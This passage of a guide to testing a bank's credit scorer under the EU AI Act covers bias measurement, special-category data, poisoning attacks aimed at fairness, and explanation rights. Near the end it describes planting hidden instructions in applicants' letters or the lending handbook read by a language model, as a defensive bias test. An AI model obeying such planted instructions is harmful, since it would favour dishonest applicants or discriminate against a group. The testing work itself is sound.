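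Combining attributes also makes the groups smaller. With 40 people in a group and an approval rate of 88%, the 95% confidence interval is about plus or minus 10 points. One of the guiding questions in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* is whether the test sample is still large enough once it is divided into groups. For rare combinations it often won't be. The bank should then report that it couldn't measure the gap, rather than that it found none.

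Testing many groups produces false alarms. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and no real gap exists, there is about a 64% chance that at least one looks significant. The test plan should name a few main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as leads to check on new data.

### Obtaining group labels

A tester needs to know which group each applicant belongs to. The bank probably has records of sex and age. Neither is a special category of personal data under EU data protection law, so the ordinary rules govern their use in a test. Racial or ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation are special categories, which are subject to much stricter rules.

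Guessing ethnicity from names or postcodes doesn't avoid those rules, because the guess is likely to count as sensitive data too. Wrong guesses also make gaps between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the guess is wrong for 20% of each, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 6. The bank could ask past applicants to state their ethnicity voluntarily, but people it treated badly may be less willing to answer.

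The rule on special-category data used to be in Article 10(5). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 deleted that paragraph and moved the rule to a new article, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces as *Article 4a*. A provider of a high-risk system may process such data only exceptionally, to the extent "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias under Article 10(2)(f) and (g). Data protection law continues to apply, and the provider must also meet six conditions:

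- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and the provider applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
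- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data wouldn't have been enough.

The amendment left these conditions largely unchanged but widened who can rely on them. Deployers of high-risk systems may now use special-category data for bias testing, as may providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. A bank that buys a scoring system can therefore use data on its own customers' ethnicity to test the system for bias. Article 4a allows but does not require these additional users to run such tests. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the requirement of strict necessity, according to the National Law Review, and the final text applies it to everyone.

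The old paragraph, Article 10(5), was among the high-risk rules, most of which don't apply until December 2027 or later. Article 4a is in Chapter I, which already applies, so the permission has been available since the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. According to a recital, providers need it to prepare for the high-risk rules. Some guidance still cites the old paragraph, including the recruitment checklist, which has a question about whether the provider complied with Article 10(5).

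Two of the conditions cause practical problems. The ban on access by other parties makes it doubtful whether an outside auditor may see the labels. The bank could run the auditor's code itself and hand over only group totals, as long as the groups are large enough that nobody can be identified. The deletion rule complicates later tests, because the bank needs labels again to check that a correction worked. It should plan that check within the retention period and can't keep everyone's ethnicity on file in case it becomes useful.

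### The result for the bank's scorer

In the bank's test set of 1,000 past applicants, all of whom repaid, the scorer approves 450 of the 500 in group A and 440 of the 500 in group B. The rates are 90% and 88%, so the equal-opportunity gap is 2 percentage points. The 95% interval around it is

0.02 ± 1.96 · √(0.90 · 0.10 / 500 + 0.88 · 0.12 / 500) ≈ 0.02 ± 0.039

The true gap among similar applicants could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 1.9 points in favour of group B to 5.9 points in favour of group A. The test can't rule out either a gap of zero or a gap of 5 points. If the bank had set an acceptance threshold of 5 points, it could report that the measured gap was below the threshold, but not that the true gap was very probably below it.

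With about 1,880 people in each group, the interval would narrow to plus or minus 2 points. The bank would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points.

The same result can sound better or worse depending on how the bank presents it. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.98. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, so this result is well clear of it. But the scorer wrongly refuses 20% more people in group B than in group A (60 compared with 50). The four-fifths rule is a weak check when most people get approved. Group B's approval rate could fall to 72% before the ratio dropped below 0.8, and the scorer would then be refusing 28% of group B's deserving applicants, compared with 10% of group A's.

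The test set has no defaulters, so the bank needs another set to check equalised odds or calibration. It also includes only people who got a loan under the bank's earlier process. If that process was stricter with group B, the group B members in the set were unusually strong applicants, and the measured gap may be too small. The figures apply only to unaltered data, and an attack could affect the groups differently.

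### Finding the cause and retesting

Testers can't identify the cause of a gap between demographic groups from the gap alone. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) names three possible causes in its title, and each calls for a different check.

Underrepresentation means the training data contains too few members of a group. The tester can add records from group B in steps, retrain each time and see whether the errors for that group keep falling. If they do, more data is a promising remedy.

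Label bias means that the recorded outcome is wrong more often for one group. Suppose the bank records anyone more than 30 days late as a defaulter, and many people in group B have seasonal jobs and repay in full after the harvest. The scorer will learn to reject them, and an ordinary accuracy test won't detect the mistake because the test data has the same wrong labels. The tester has to open a sample of files and check whether the borrowers repaid.

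A proxy is an input that reveals a protected trait without naming it. To look for proxies, the tester can train a second model to predict the applicant's group from the scorer's inputs. If its predictions are much better than chance, the inputs contain information about the group. The tester can then remove or alter the inputs one at a time to see which ones affect the gap between groups.

Sometimes a demographic trait is itself one of the inputs. Deman describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities' algorithm used nationality as a risk factor and gave people without Dutch citizenship higher risk scores. The authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. Anyone who read the list of inputs could have spotted the problem before calculating any rates.

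In the toy formula from the first section, the number of overdrawn months could be a proxy for group membership. Suppose employers in group B's main line of work pay wages on the third of the month, while rent is due on the first. An account then goes overdrawn for two days even though its owner can pay. One extra overdrawn month can be enough for the bank to refuse them the loan. The bank could count only months with more than five overdrawn days and retrain the formula.

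This comparison also matters legally because a rule that disadvantages a group has to be necessary. The bank would struggle to show that the old count is necessary if the new one predicts repayment just as well with a smaller gap. The tester should therefore keep the results for versions the bank considered and rejected.

Setting a lower cut-off for group B would close the gap faster, but it is legally risky. The bank would treat two applicants with the same score differently because of a protected trait, which looks like direct discrimination against the applicant from group A. For special categories of data, the bank would also need to know each new applicant's group when it makes the decision. This is hard to reconcile with the permission to use such data, which is exceptional and requires the data to be deleted afterwards.

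After any correction, the bank has to repeat the whole comparison, including the effect on defaulters and on groups that had no problem before. Suppose the retrained scorer approves 452 people in group A and 449 in group B. The gap has shrunk to 0.6 points, but the interval is still plus or minus 3.7 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. If the bank tried 20 versions and kept the one with the smallest gap on this test set, chance is a likely explanation. The bank needs to test the chosen version on applicants it did not use to make the choice.

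### Feedback loops

A credit scorer that is too strict with one group may never receive the evidence that would correct it. When a bank approves an applicant who then defaults, it records the default and can use it to train the next version of the scorer, but when it refuses an applicant who would have repaid, it never finds out. Mistakes in an applicant's favour therefore tend to get corrected, while mistakes against an applicant can last for years. These mistakes can also grow, because approving fewer people in that group leaves fewer examples of good borrowers for the next round of training.

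Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops as far as possible, and to address any that remain. In the European Commission's text, this duty applies only to systems that "continue to learn" after release. That clearly includes a credit scorer that updates itself after each repayment, and less clearly a fixed scorer that the bank's staff retrain once a year. The bank has little to gain from arguing that the fixed scorer is exempt, because Article 10(2)(f) singles out the same problem in the data, whether or not the system continues to learn.

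To test for a feedback loop, the bank can simulate several rounds on old loans. It trains a scorer, deletes the repayment records of everyone that scorer would have refused, trains the next version on the rest, and repeats. If group B's approval rate falls from round to round, the loop is harming that group. The bank might already approve a small random share of applicants below the cut-off to monitor accuracy. Their repayment records would supply some of the missing evidence, but the bank should check that the share includes enough people from each group.

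Deman argues that the Act leaves a gap around emergent bias, which arises only once a system is in use. A simulation can't predict every such case, so the bank should also repeat the group comparison on live decisions.

### When the system is a language model

A tester can read the list of inputs to a scorer that uses 20 numbers. A language model that assesses CVs or loan letters processes names, schools, hobbies and phrasing, any of which may reveal a protected trait. Testers often check such systems with name swaps, in which they give the model two copies of a document that differ only in a name associated with a particular sex or ethnicity, and compare the results.

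In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned social identities to about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs and had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score them. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications but gave Black men lower scores, a pattern that testing sex or race alone would have obscured. The researchers estimated that, at a given hiring threshold, these differences could change the probability of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

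Simple instructions not to discriminate had seemed to remove bias in earlier, artificial tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

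Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, so their figures are weak evidence of how a system a bank might buy today would behave. The studies also disagree about Black men, which suggests that the result depends on the model, the task and the wording of the prompt. A provider should therefore test the exact prompt it will use with realistic documents, run each one several times, and test again whenever its supplier updates the model.

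Name-swap tests change only the name, so they can't detect whether a model penalizes career breaks, which may be more common among women. A recruitment tool could pass a name-swap test and still have a large equal-opportunity gap among real candidates, so the provider needs to measure that gap as well as run name swaps.

Karvonen and Marks also reduced the differences to below 2.5% by finding and neutralising the directions inside a model that represent race and sex. This requires access to the model's internal workings, which a bank renting a closed model doesn't have.

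Researchers, including staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, wrote a checklist of 488 guiding questions for a provider that builds a recruitment system on another company's language model. For Article 10, the questions cover which laws the provider used to define bias, whether postcodes, schools or gaps in employment act as proxies, and whether shortlists produced by the system end up in later test data. The provider also has to consider bias at each stage, because a model that misreads unusual CV layouts may harm a candidate before scoring begins.

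The checklist applies its Article 10 questions only to testing data. This fits Article 10(6), which limits the data duties to testing data for systems developed without training a model. It is debatable whether a system built on a language model qualifies, since someone trained that model, though not the recruitment provider. If it does qualify, no one responsible for the recruitment system has to examine the training data that shaped how the model assesses candidates, which makes the provider's own tests of the system's output more important.

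## Testing whether an attack can cause or widen demographic bias

On unaltered data, the bank's scorer approves 90% of repaying applicants in group A and 88% in group B. In the attack test, where someone tampers with reported incomes and payment dates, it still approves 70% of all repaying applicants. These results don't show whether the 190 approvals that the attack overturned came equally from both groups or mostly from one.

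The methods for testing whether an attack can cause or widen demographic bias come from research, most of it published since 2020. No article of the Act specifies such a test, but the articles that support one are law and will bind the bank from December 2027.

### A gap that appears only under attack

Suppose the bank sorts the results of its attack test by group.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
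|---|---|---|---|
| Approved on unaltered data | 450 of 500 (90%) | 440 of 500 (88%) | 2 points |
| Still approved under attack | 400 of 500 (80%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 20 points |
| Approvals overturned by the attack | 50 of 450 (11%) | 140 of 440 (32%) | 21 points |

The scorer would pass an attack test that required 65% robust accuracy and a bias test that allowed a 5-point gap on unaltered data. During an attack, it would still refuse two in five deserving applicants from group B.

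Chance is not a plausible explanation. The 95% interval for the equal-opportunity gap under attack is

0.20 ± 1.96 · √(0.80 · 0.20 / 500 + 0.60 · 0.40 / 500) ≈ 0.20 ± 0.055

The gap grew by 18 ± 4.7 points, from 2 to 20. This interval is slightly narrower because the bank scored the same people twice.

The last row of the table assumes that the attack causes no new approvals. This is true by definition if the tester counts only applicants whom the scorer approved both before and after the attack. But if the tester alters the feed and counts all approvals afterwards, new approvals can offset lost ones in the total. For example, if 20 people in group B had gained approval, a final count of 300 would mean that 160 had lost it, or 36% of those originally approved. The tester should therefore store the decision for each applicant before and after the attack.

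A robustness disparity is a difference between groups in how easily an attack or disturbance changes the system's output. It can arise because one group's scores lie closer to the cut-off, because an attacker poisons the training data to harm one group, or because a defence protects one group better than another.

### When one group scores closer to the cut-off

The approval rate on unaltered data depends on how many applicants score above the cut-off. The rate under attack also depends on how far above it they score. In the toy formula from the first section, an applicant who earns 3,000 euros a month has a repayment probability of 0.88 and one who earns 1,900 euros has 0.71, if neither was ever overdrawn. With a cut-off of 0.70, the lender approves both. If an attacker lowers both incomes by 3%, the first applicant drops to 0.87 and is still approved, while the second drops just below 0.70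 and is rejected.

Payment dates can have a similar effect. A two-day delay makes a worker's account look overdrawn if wages arrive the day before the rent is due, but not if they arrive a week earlier. Groups that tend to work in different industries may therefore differ in how exposed they are, even when their incomes match.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) called this problem robustness bias in *Fairness Through Robustness*. In their toy example, a classifier gets every case right, but an attack of a given size can change its decisions for 70% of one group and 30% of the other. A second classifier, with a different decision boundary, also gets every case right, but the same attack can change its decisions for 30% of each group. The two classifiers have the same accuracy and the same score on any fairness metric calculated from their decisions on unaltered data.

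Let *d*(*x*) be the distance from person *x* to the nearest point where the decision changes, and τ the size of the attack. Their measure for a group *G* is

RB(*G*, τ) = | P(*d*(*x*) > τ | *x* in *G*, correct) − P(*d*(*x*) > τ | *x* not in *G*, correct) |

For the bank, *d*(*x*) > τ means the attack found no permitted change that overturns a correct approval. This holds for 68% of approved applicants in group B and 89% in group A, so the measure is about 0.21.

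Nanda and colleagues then tested image classifiers, including several that guessed a person's age group from a photograph, a task they describe as flawed. Across all the models they compared, photographs labelled Black tended to be easier to attack and those labelled Asian harder. The results for some age groups varied from model to model. Models first trained on a general image collection already had disparities, which could persist after further training on faces. A bank that builds on a pre-trained component therefore can't assume that its own balanced data will remove these disparities.

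Newer results support the claim that groups can differ, but they don't show how to predict which group will be worse off. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested models that use Adult, an old set of US census records, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Their attack could shift six numeric fields by up to 0.3 standard deviations each. It succeeded about three times as often against men as against women: 19% versus 6% for a logistic regression, and 24% versus 9% for a small neural network.

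The success rates cover all correct predictions, including correct predictions that someone earns less, so they do not show that high-earning men were more at risk than high-earning women. The models rated fewer than one in ten women as high earners, so most of their correct predictions about women were probably too far from the cut-off to overturn.

The results differ for actual high earners. In the logistic regression, the attack cut the share of high-earning men the model recognised from 62% to 49%, and the share of women from 49% to 35%. The model therefore lost about 20% of the men it had recognised and 29% of the women. In the neural network, the loss was about 23% for both groups. The bank should therefore calculate attack success among applicants who repay, because including correctly refused defaulters could make the wrong group appear more affected.

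The result also depended on the fairness measure. The attack widened the difference in selection rates by 4.9 points in one model and 5.6 in the other, but the equal-opportunity gap grew by 1.8 points in the first model and shrank by 1.6 in the second. Each figure is an average of only three runs on one dataset, and the women's results varied by several points between runs.

Some attacks harm all demographic groups about equally. *FIDA* (2026) describes an attack that plants a hidden trigger in a face-analysis model. The attack succeeded on 99.1% to 99.7% of images in each of four racial groups. The test found almost no difference between the groups, but an attack that nearly always works leaves almost no room for one. A tester who gets similar results should repeat the test with a weaker attack.

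A large difference between very small groups may mean little. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), attempts to make AI models mistake one celebrity for another succeeded at most 29% of the time when Black celebrities were involved, compared with 62% among white celebrities. Each group had only three people, so the figures are weak evidence about anyone else.

### Poisoned training data aimed at one group

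An attacker who can tamper with the training data can use poisoned records to make the cut-off disadvantage a chosen group, even one that wasn't already near it. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) describes such an attack. The attack takes a genuine record, reverses its outcome, adds it to the training data and retrains the model. It then measures how far the new model rejects the disadvantaged group and favours the other, changes the record's values in the direction that makes this worse, and repeats.

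They tested the attack on artificial data and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 people used to predict rearrest after release from jail in a Florida county. The attack widened the differences between groups and had a smaller effect on accuracy. It also worked when the attacker had no access to the real model and developed the attack on a substitute, although this version became erratic once more than about 20% of the training data was poisoned. The effect transferred well to some other types of model but was weaker on decision trees and random forests, which many lenders use.

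Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, tested their attacks on German Credit, a standard set of loan records, as well as on COMPAS and a survey of drug use, with gender as the protected trait. In their simplest method, the anchoring attack, the attacker picks a real person and adds false records that closely resemble that person and belong to the same group but have the opposite outcome. In the bank's case, an attacker might take a typical good borrower from group B and add dozens of near-copies who defaulted.

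They suggest that an attacker might want to profit from biased loan decisions, or to discredit an institution by making its model look unfair. The second motive matters for a bank's threat model because the usual list of fraudsters and extortionists leaves out attackers who want to cause a discrimination scandal.

Both groups of researchers also ran a poisoning attack designed only to reduce accuracy, and found that it affected fairness much less than the attacks aimed at fairness. A bank that has tested only how poisoning affects accuracy therefore doesn't know what a fairness attack could do.

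*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) is the best recent check on this work. Its new attack raised both bias measures in all 12 combinations of three datasets and four types of model. For a logistic regression on German Credit, the difference in selection rates grew by 78 points. When Chan and Tong reran the anchoring attack on the same data and model, one version widened the difference by 37 points and lowered accuracy by only 6.5 points. On a nearest-neighbour model, which judges each applicant by the most similar past cases, every version of the anchoring attack they tried made the differences smaller.

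These large effects required a lot of poisoned data. Chan and Tong's abstract refers to a small fraction of crafted records, but their main results come from adding as many false records as there were genuine ones. Their own attack also reduced accuracy by 4 to 42 points, which most banks would notice. Their models received gender as an input, which gives the attacker an easy target. The finding that poisoning can target fairness has held up well, but there is much weaker evidence that an attacker could do great damage unnoticed.

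The bank can adapt its ordinary poisoning test to find out how much of this poisoning its own scorer can withstand. It marks some repaid loans in group B as defaults, retrains the scorer, and measures the equal-opportunity gap on its clean test set. It should report the corrupted records as a share of group B's records and of the whole dataset. If 10,000 of the 50,000 loans in the training data went to people in group B, corrupting 500 of those records affects 1% of the data but 5% of the group's records, so an alarm set to react to changes in the whole dataset may not go off.

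Removing demographic information from a model's inputs may limit the bias an attack can cause. In *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025), researchers reversed the lung cancer labels of patients of one sex. As they corrupted more labels, the bias measure for an ordinary model rose close to its maximum of 1. When they removed demographic information from the processed scans beforehand, it never exceeded 0.046. But a model that can't distinguish men from women may spread the errors across both, so testers of this defence should check accuracy in each group as well as the gap between groups.

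### Defences that protect groups unequally

The usual defence against small, deliberate changes to inputs is adversarial training, in which developers train the model to answer correctly on inputs altered by an attack. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that its benefits can vary widely between classes. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures divided equally into ten classes. Before the defence, their attack fooled the model on every picture. Afterwards, it succeeded on about 82% of cats and 34% of cars. The defence also made the model worse at recognising unaltered pictures, and it misclassified about a third of cats and 6% of cars.

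Their explanation uses two classes of data, one tightly clustered and the other spread out. Adversarial training in effect moves every example towards the other class, as an attacker would, and then looks for the best dividing line. Bringing the classes closer together shifts that line towards the spread-out class, so more of its members fall on the wrong side even when nobody attacks.

The classes in the experiment, cats and cars, are not demographic groups, which limits what it shows. In credit scoring, the classes are people who repay and people who default, and each demographic group contains both. The result carries over only if good borrowers in group B are harder for the model to recognise, perhaps because their incomes vary more. The uneven effect on classes seems persistent. *Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (2023) reviewed several proposed remedies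 and concluded that the results were still unsatisfactory.

On the census data, adversarial training was much better at limiting the attack's effect. Rivas and Frank found that it removed 86% to 90% of the growth in the selection-rate difference that their attack caused, but barely changed the initial difference of about 19 points. The defence also made the logistic regression miss more high earners when there was no attack. The share of high-earning men it recognised fell by 4 points, and the share of high-earning women by 9. In the neural network, both shares fell by only about 2 points.

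They also tried to control the selection-rate difference during adversarial training. At the strictest setting, the logistic regression's difference under attack fell to just 0.25 points, but the model was then about 20 points less likely to recognise a high-earning man than a high-earning woman. At a milder setting, most of the improvement came from approving fewer men, with little gain for women. A bank that reported only the selection-rate difference would have missed both effects.

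Suppose the bank retrains its scorer in this way and repeats the test.

| | Group A before | Group B before | Group A after | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved on unaltered data | 450 | 440 | 445 | 415 |
| Still approved under attack | 400 | 300 | 430 | 340 |

Robust accuracy rises from 70% to 77%, and both groups do better under attack. But on unaltered data, the gap between the groups grows from 2 points to 6 because the scorer now rejects 25 more deserving people in group B. If attacks are rare, the defence could easily harm group B more than the attacks it prevents would.

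The two usual ways of comparing attack success between groups, the difference and the ratio, also give opposite results here. The attack now overturns 3% of approvals in group A and 18% in group B. The difference has shrunk from 21 points to 15, while the ratio has grown from about 3 to more than 5. The bank should decide before the test which measure it will use.

### Running the test

The tester runs the same attack on each group with the same limits, knowledge of the model and number of attempts, then reports robust accuracy and attack success separately for each group, with the underlying counts. Trying several limits, for example income changes of 1%, 3% and 5%, helps because a disparity may appear only at intermediate strengths. A very weak attack fails against everyone, and a very strong one always succeeds.

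Identical limits on the attacker for each group make the comparison fair but may be unrealistic. If many people in group B bank with a small lender whose data connection is poorly protected, an attacker may be able to change their records more than other people's. The bank should run a second test with the limits it considers realistic for each group, and report it next to the first.

A search that works badly on one group can also create a false disparity. The attack shows only that robust accuracy is at most 80% in group A and 60% in group B, and a better search might bring group A down to 60% too. Where solver software can prove that no permitted change overturns a decision, the tester can bound the gap. If the 640 approvals certified in the earlier example consist of 380 in group A and 260 in group B, true robust accuracy is between 76% and 80% for A and between 52% and 60% for B, so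 the true gap for the tested applicants is between 16 and 28 points.

Approximate methods need more caution. Nanda and colleagues used several to judge whether a given group was more or less robust than the rest, and compared the results with an exact calculation for simple models. Two attack methods each matched the exact calculation for 125 of 151 groups. Randomised smoothing, which estimates a safe distance by adding noise, matched it for only 101.

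#### Attacks aimed at the gap

An ordinary attack tries to cause as many errors as possible, while a fairness attack tries to widen the gap in outcomes between groups. *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023) reports the rates of correct decisions for white and Black people separately under each attack. The bank can also report its own results separately for each attack. For the fairness attack, it would search for changes that get applicants in group B refused and applicants in group A approved. If the attack pushed 20 of group A's 50 wrongly refused applicants over the cut-off, group A's approval rate would rise to 94% while group B's fell to 60%, a gap of 34 points.

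That figure is for an attacker who can alter every record and who knows each applicant's group or can guess it from names or addresses. Someone working for the data supplier might be able to do this, but an ordinary applicant could not. The tester should also run the attack against the other group, because the group that does worse in normal operation is not always easier to harm.

#### Comparison with random noise

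The tester then replaces the attack with random changes within the same limits, drawn many times for each applicant. Suppose the scorer still approves 89% of group A and 85% of group B on average. A gap of 4 points under noise and 20 under attack suggests that the disparity comes mainly from weak spots an attacker has to look for. If noise alone had produced a gap of 15 points, ordinary data errors would be harming group B, and the bank would have a problem under Article 15(4) even without an attack. This comparison is easy to add to existing tests. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which tests a model for loans between private individuals, already includes random noise alongside three deliberate attacks.

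*Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) is the largest demonstration of a demographic disparity under noise. It tested three commercial and three academic systems for face detection, the step in which software locates a face in a picture. The researchers applied 15 kinds of disturbance, such as blur and snow, at five strengths to 66,662 photographs, producing more than five million images. The systems always did worse on the oldest people than on the middle-aged. On the one dataset with skin-type labels, all six did worse on darker skin. In 19 of 24 combinations of system and dataset, they did worse on people who looked masculine, which surprised the researchers because earlier audits of face recognition had found bias against women.

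With so many images, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022), which the study builds on, calls some of the gender differences very small. The bank should therefore report the size of a disparity, not just whether it is statistically significant.

Dooley and colleagues had no record of where the faces were, so they compared each system's output on the disturbed image with its output on the original. The bank can do the same. It doesn't need to know who repaid to count how many decisions a disturbance changes, so it can include recent applicants and people it refused, who are missing from its test set. This gives much larger samples, but the bank can't tell a harmful change from one that corrects a mistake.

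#### Retesting after a defence

After adding any defence, the tester has to build a new attack against the new model. Rivas and Frank trained one neural network on a fixed set of altered records made to fool an earlier model. An attack built for that network succeeded 94% of the time. When they generated fresh attacks throughout training, the success rate was 3%. A tester who had reused the old altered records could have missed the first network's weakness.

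### Language models

An attack on a language model may be a sentence in the prompt. *FLEX* (2025) tests whether models stay fair under pressure by telling a model to speak like a "terrible" member of some group, then asking a question whose right answer is "unknown". The two wrong options are a stereotype and its opposite, and choosing either may reflect bias. *Improving Fairness in LLMs Through Testing-Time Adversaries* (2025) tested Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on descriptions of people from the COMPAS data with eight different prompts. A malicious prompt increased the measured bias.

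The models in these studies are out of date, but the general lesson is still useful. A model that treats groups equally under a neutral prompt may not do so under a hostile one. The researchers put the hostile text in the prompt, whereas someone attacking the bank would more likely hide it in a document.

If the bank uses a language model to summarise applicants' letters, the tester can prepare 200 pairs of letters that differ only in whether the applicant's name is associated with group A or group B, plant the same hidden instruction in every letter, and count how often the model follows it. If the instruction asks for a flattering summary and works in 30 of the group A letters but only 18 of the group B letters, dishonest applicants from group A gain an advantage over everyone else. Suppose it worked in both letters in 10 of the pairs, only in the group A letter in 20, and only in the group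 B letter in 8. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 about 4% of the time, so the result is a reason to test more pairs.

An attacker who wanted to widen the gap could instead add a line to a document that the model consults for every application, such as the bank's lending handbook. The line could tell the model to treat applicants of a certain nationality as unreliable. To test for this, the bank plants such a line in a copy of the handbook and repeats its normal bias test.

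### The legal case for the test

Since no article mentions attack results by group, the duty to produce them has to follow from several provisions together:

1. Article 15(5) requires resilience against third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's outputs. Someone who tampers with the feed so that the scorer refuses good applicants alters its outputs, whichever group those applicants belong to.
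2. Article 9 requires the provider to identify and address reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. Non-discrimination is one of these rights, under Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.
3. Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure compliance with the whole Section, which contains both of these articles.
4. An average result can't reveal whether an attack harms one group much more than another.

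If these premises hold, a provider that can foresee an attack on its scorer has to find out how the attack would affect each group. The second premise is the easiest to dispute, because a provider might accept that an attack is foreseeable but deny that its uneven effect is. That argument is weaker now that researchers have demonstrated the effect on several kinds of data, including loan records. The case for this duty is even stronger for poisoning, because Article 10(2)(f) separately requires the provider to examine its data for bias and isn't limited to accidental bias.

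The main objection is that the legislators mentioned performance for specific groups in Article 13 and could have done so in Article 15(5), which refers only to the system's outputs and performance. The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, likewise leaves requirements on fundamental rights to other documents. On this view, a provider that meets an overall target for robust accuracy has done what the Act requires, and group figures are merely good practice.

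This objection holds against the claim that Article 15(5) alone requires the test, but not against the argument from Article 9. Article 9 prescribes hardly any specific measurements for any risk. It requires metrics that suit the system's purpose, and an overall average is a poor metric for lending decisions if the known danger is that one group bears most of the harm. Complying with prEN 18282 wouldn't make up for the lack of a suitable metric.

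No court has ruled on this, but the better reading is that the provider must investigate the risk and has some freedom in how it does so. If a group is too small to measure attack success, the provider could examine how close its members' scores are to the cut-off, or explain why the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. A provider that had the labels and the attack results but never combined them would be harder to defend.

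Article 4a permits the use of data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias under Article 10(2)(f) and (g), which concern data sets. A test for poisoned training data fits that description well. The permission less clearly covers a test in which the training data has not been poisoned and the bias appears only when someone tampers with an applicant's record. The bank could argue that this bias reveals a weakness in the training data, such as too few examples of good borrowers from the group, but it should get legal advice before relying on this argument. It can begin by testing for bias by sex and age, which doesn't depend on Article 4a.

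## Testing whether people can get a correct explanation of a decision

The tests so far measure how often the scorer makes mistakes and which groups those mistakes affect. A refused applicant can't learn from them why the bank turned her down, so she can't judge whether her refusal was a mistake.

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act are law but won't bind the bank until December 2027, and the European standard that covers transparency is still a draft. It is uncertain whether people affected by a decision can already use their right to an explanation under Article 86. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already entitles many refused applicants to an explanation. Neither law prescribes a test, so the methods below come from research and practice.

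### Three recipients

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. To test this, the bank could give lending staff only the instructions and ten sample scores, then ask what each score means and when they would distrust it. The instructions fail the test if staff think, for example, that a score of 0.62 means the applicant paid 62% of past bills.

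Article 14 concerns the person overseeing the system, in this case a loan officer. She must be able to interpret a score correctly, override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. To do this, she needs information about the file she is reviewing, such as a warning that a month of transactions is missing.

Under Article 86, the affected person can ask the deployer what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Because the article refers to the decision and not just the system's output, the answer should include any reasons the loan officer added.

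A chart of 20 weighted inputs may help a loan officer but confuse an applicant, so the bank needs to test explanations separately for each group.

### Who can use Article 86, and from when

Article 86 applies only if the deployer has taken a decision based on output from an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal effects or affect the person similarly significantly, in a way that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Since the wording refers to the person's own view, a bank could hardly refuse to answer just because it disagrees that the decision was harmful.

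The phrase "on the basis of" is open to dispute when a human makes the final decision. A recital narrows it to decisions based mainly on the output. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) read it more broadly, to cover any use of the output that could substantially influence the outcome. On their reading, a loan applicant would still have a right to an explanation if the loan officer weighed the score along with other evidence.

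EU or national law may restrict the right to an explanation, and the article applies only where no other EU law provides that right. The person also has to ask for the explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that a spoken request is enough, and that a deployer with no reliable channel for requests breaches the article.

Article 86 appears to apply from the Act's general date of 2 August 2026, because the European Union postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a commentary by the law firm White & Case, also treats the delay as limited to Chapter III. On this reading, a refused applicant could invoke Article 86 today.

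Two other provisions make that doubtful. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes a credit scorer high-risk, doesn't apply until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already names credit scoring, so nobody needs Article 6 to identify the system. The amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. It exempts operators, including deployers, of systems already in service, so it could cover every credit scorer now in use whose design stays the same.

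An applicant therefore shouldn't count on Article 86 before December 2027, and may not be able to use it against an older scorer even then. That possible exception doesn't cover the bank in the example, because it will put its scorer into service after that date.

People also need to know that a system was involved before they can ask about it. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell them, even if the system only assisted with the decision. But that duty is in one of the postponed sections, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026).

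The Act sets no maximum fine specifically for breaches of Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner argued that member states must provide penalties anyway. The 2026 amendments support their argument, since Article 99(1) now covers "any infringement" of the Act and expressly mentions administrative fines.

### What data protection law already requires

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect people. Article 15(1)(h) entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two rulings by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) establish how these articles apply to credit scores.

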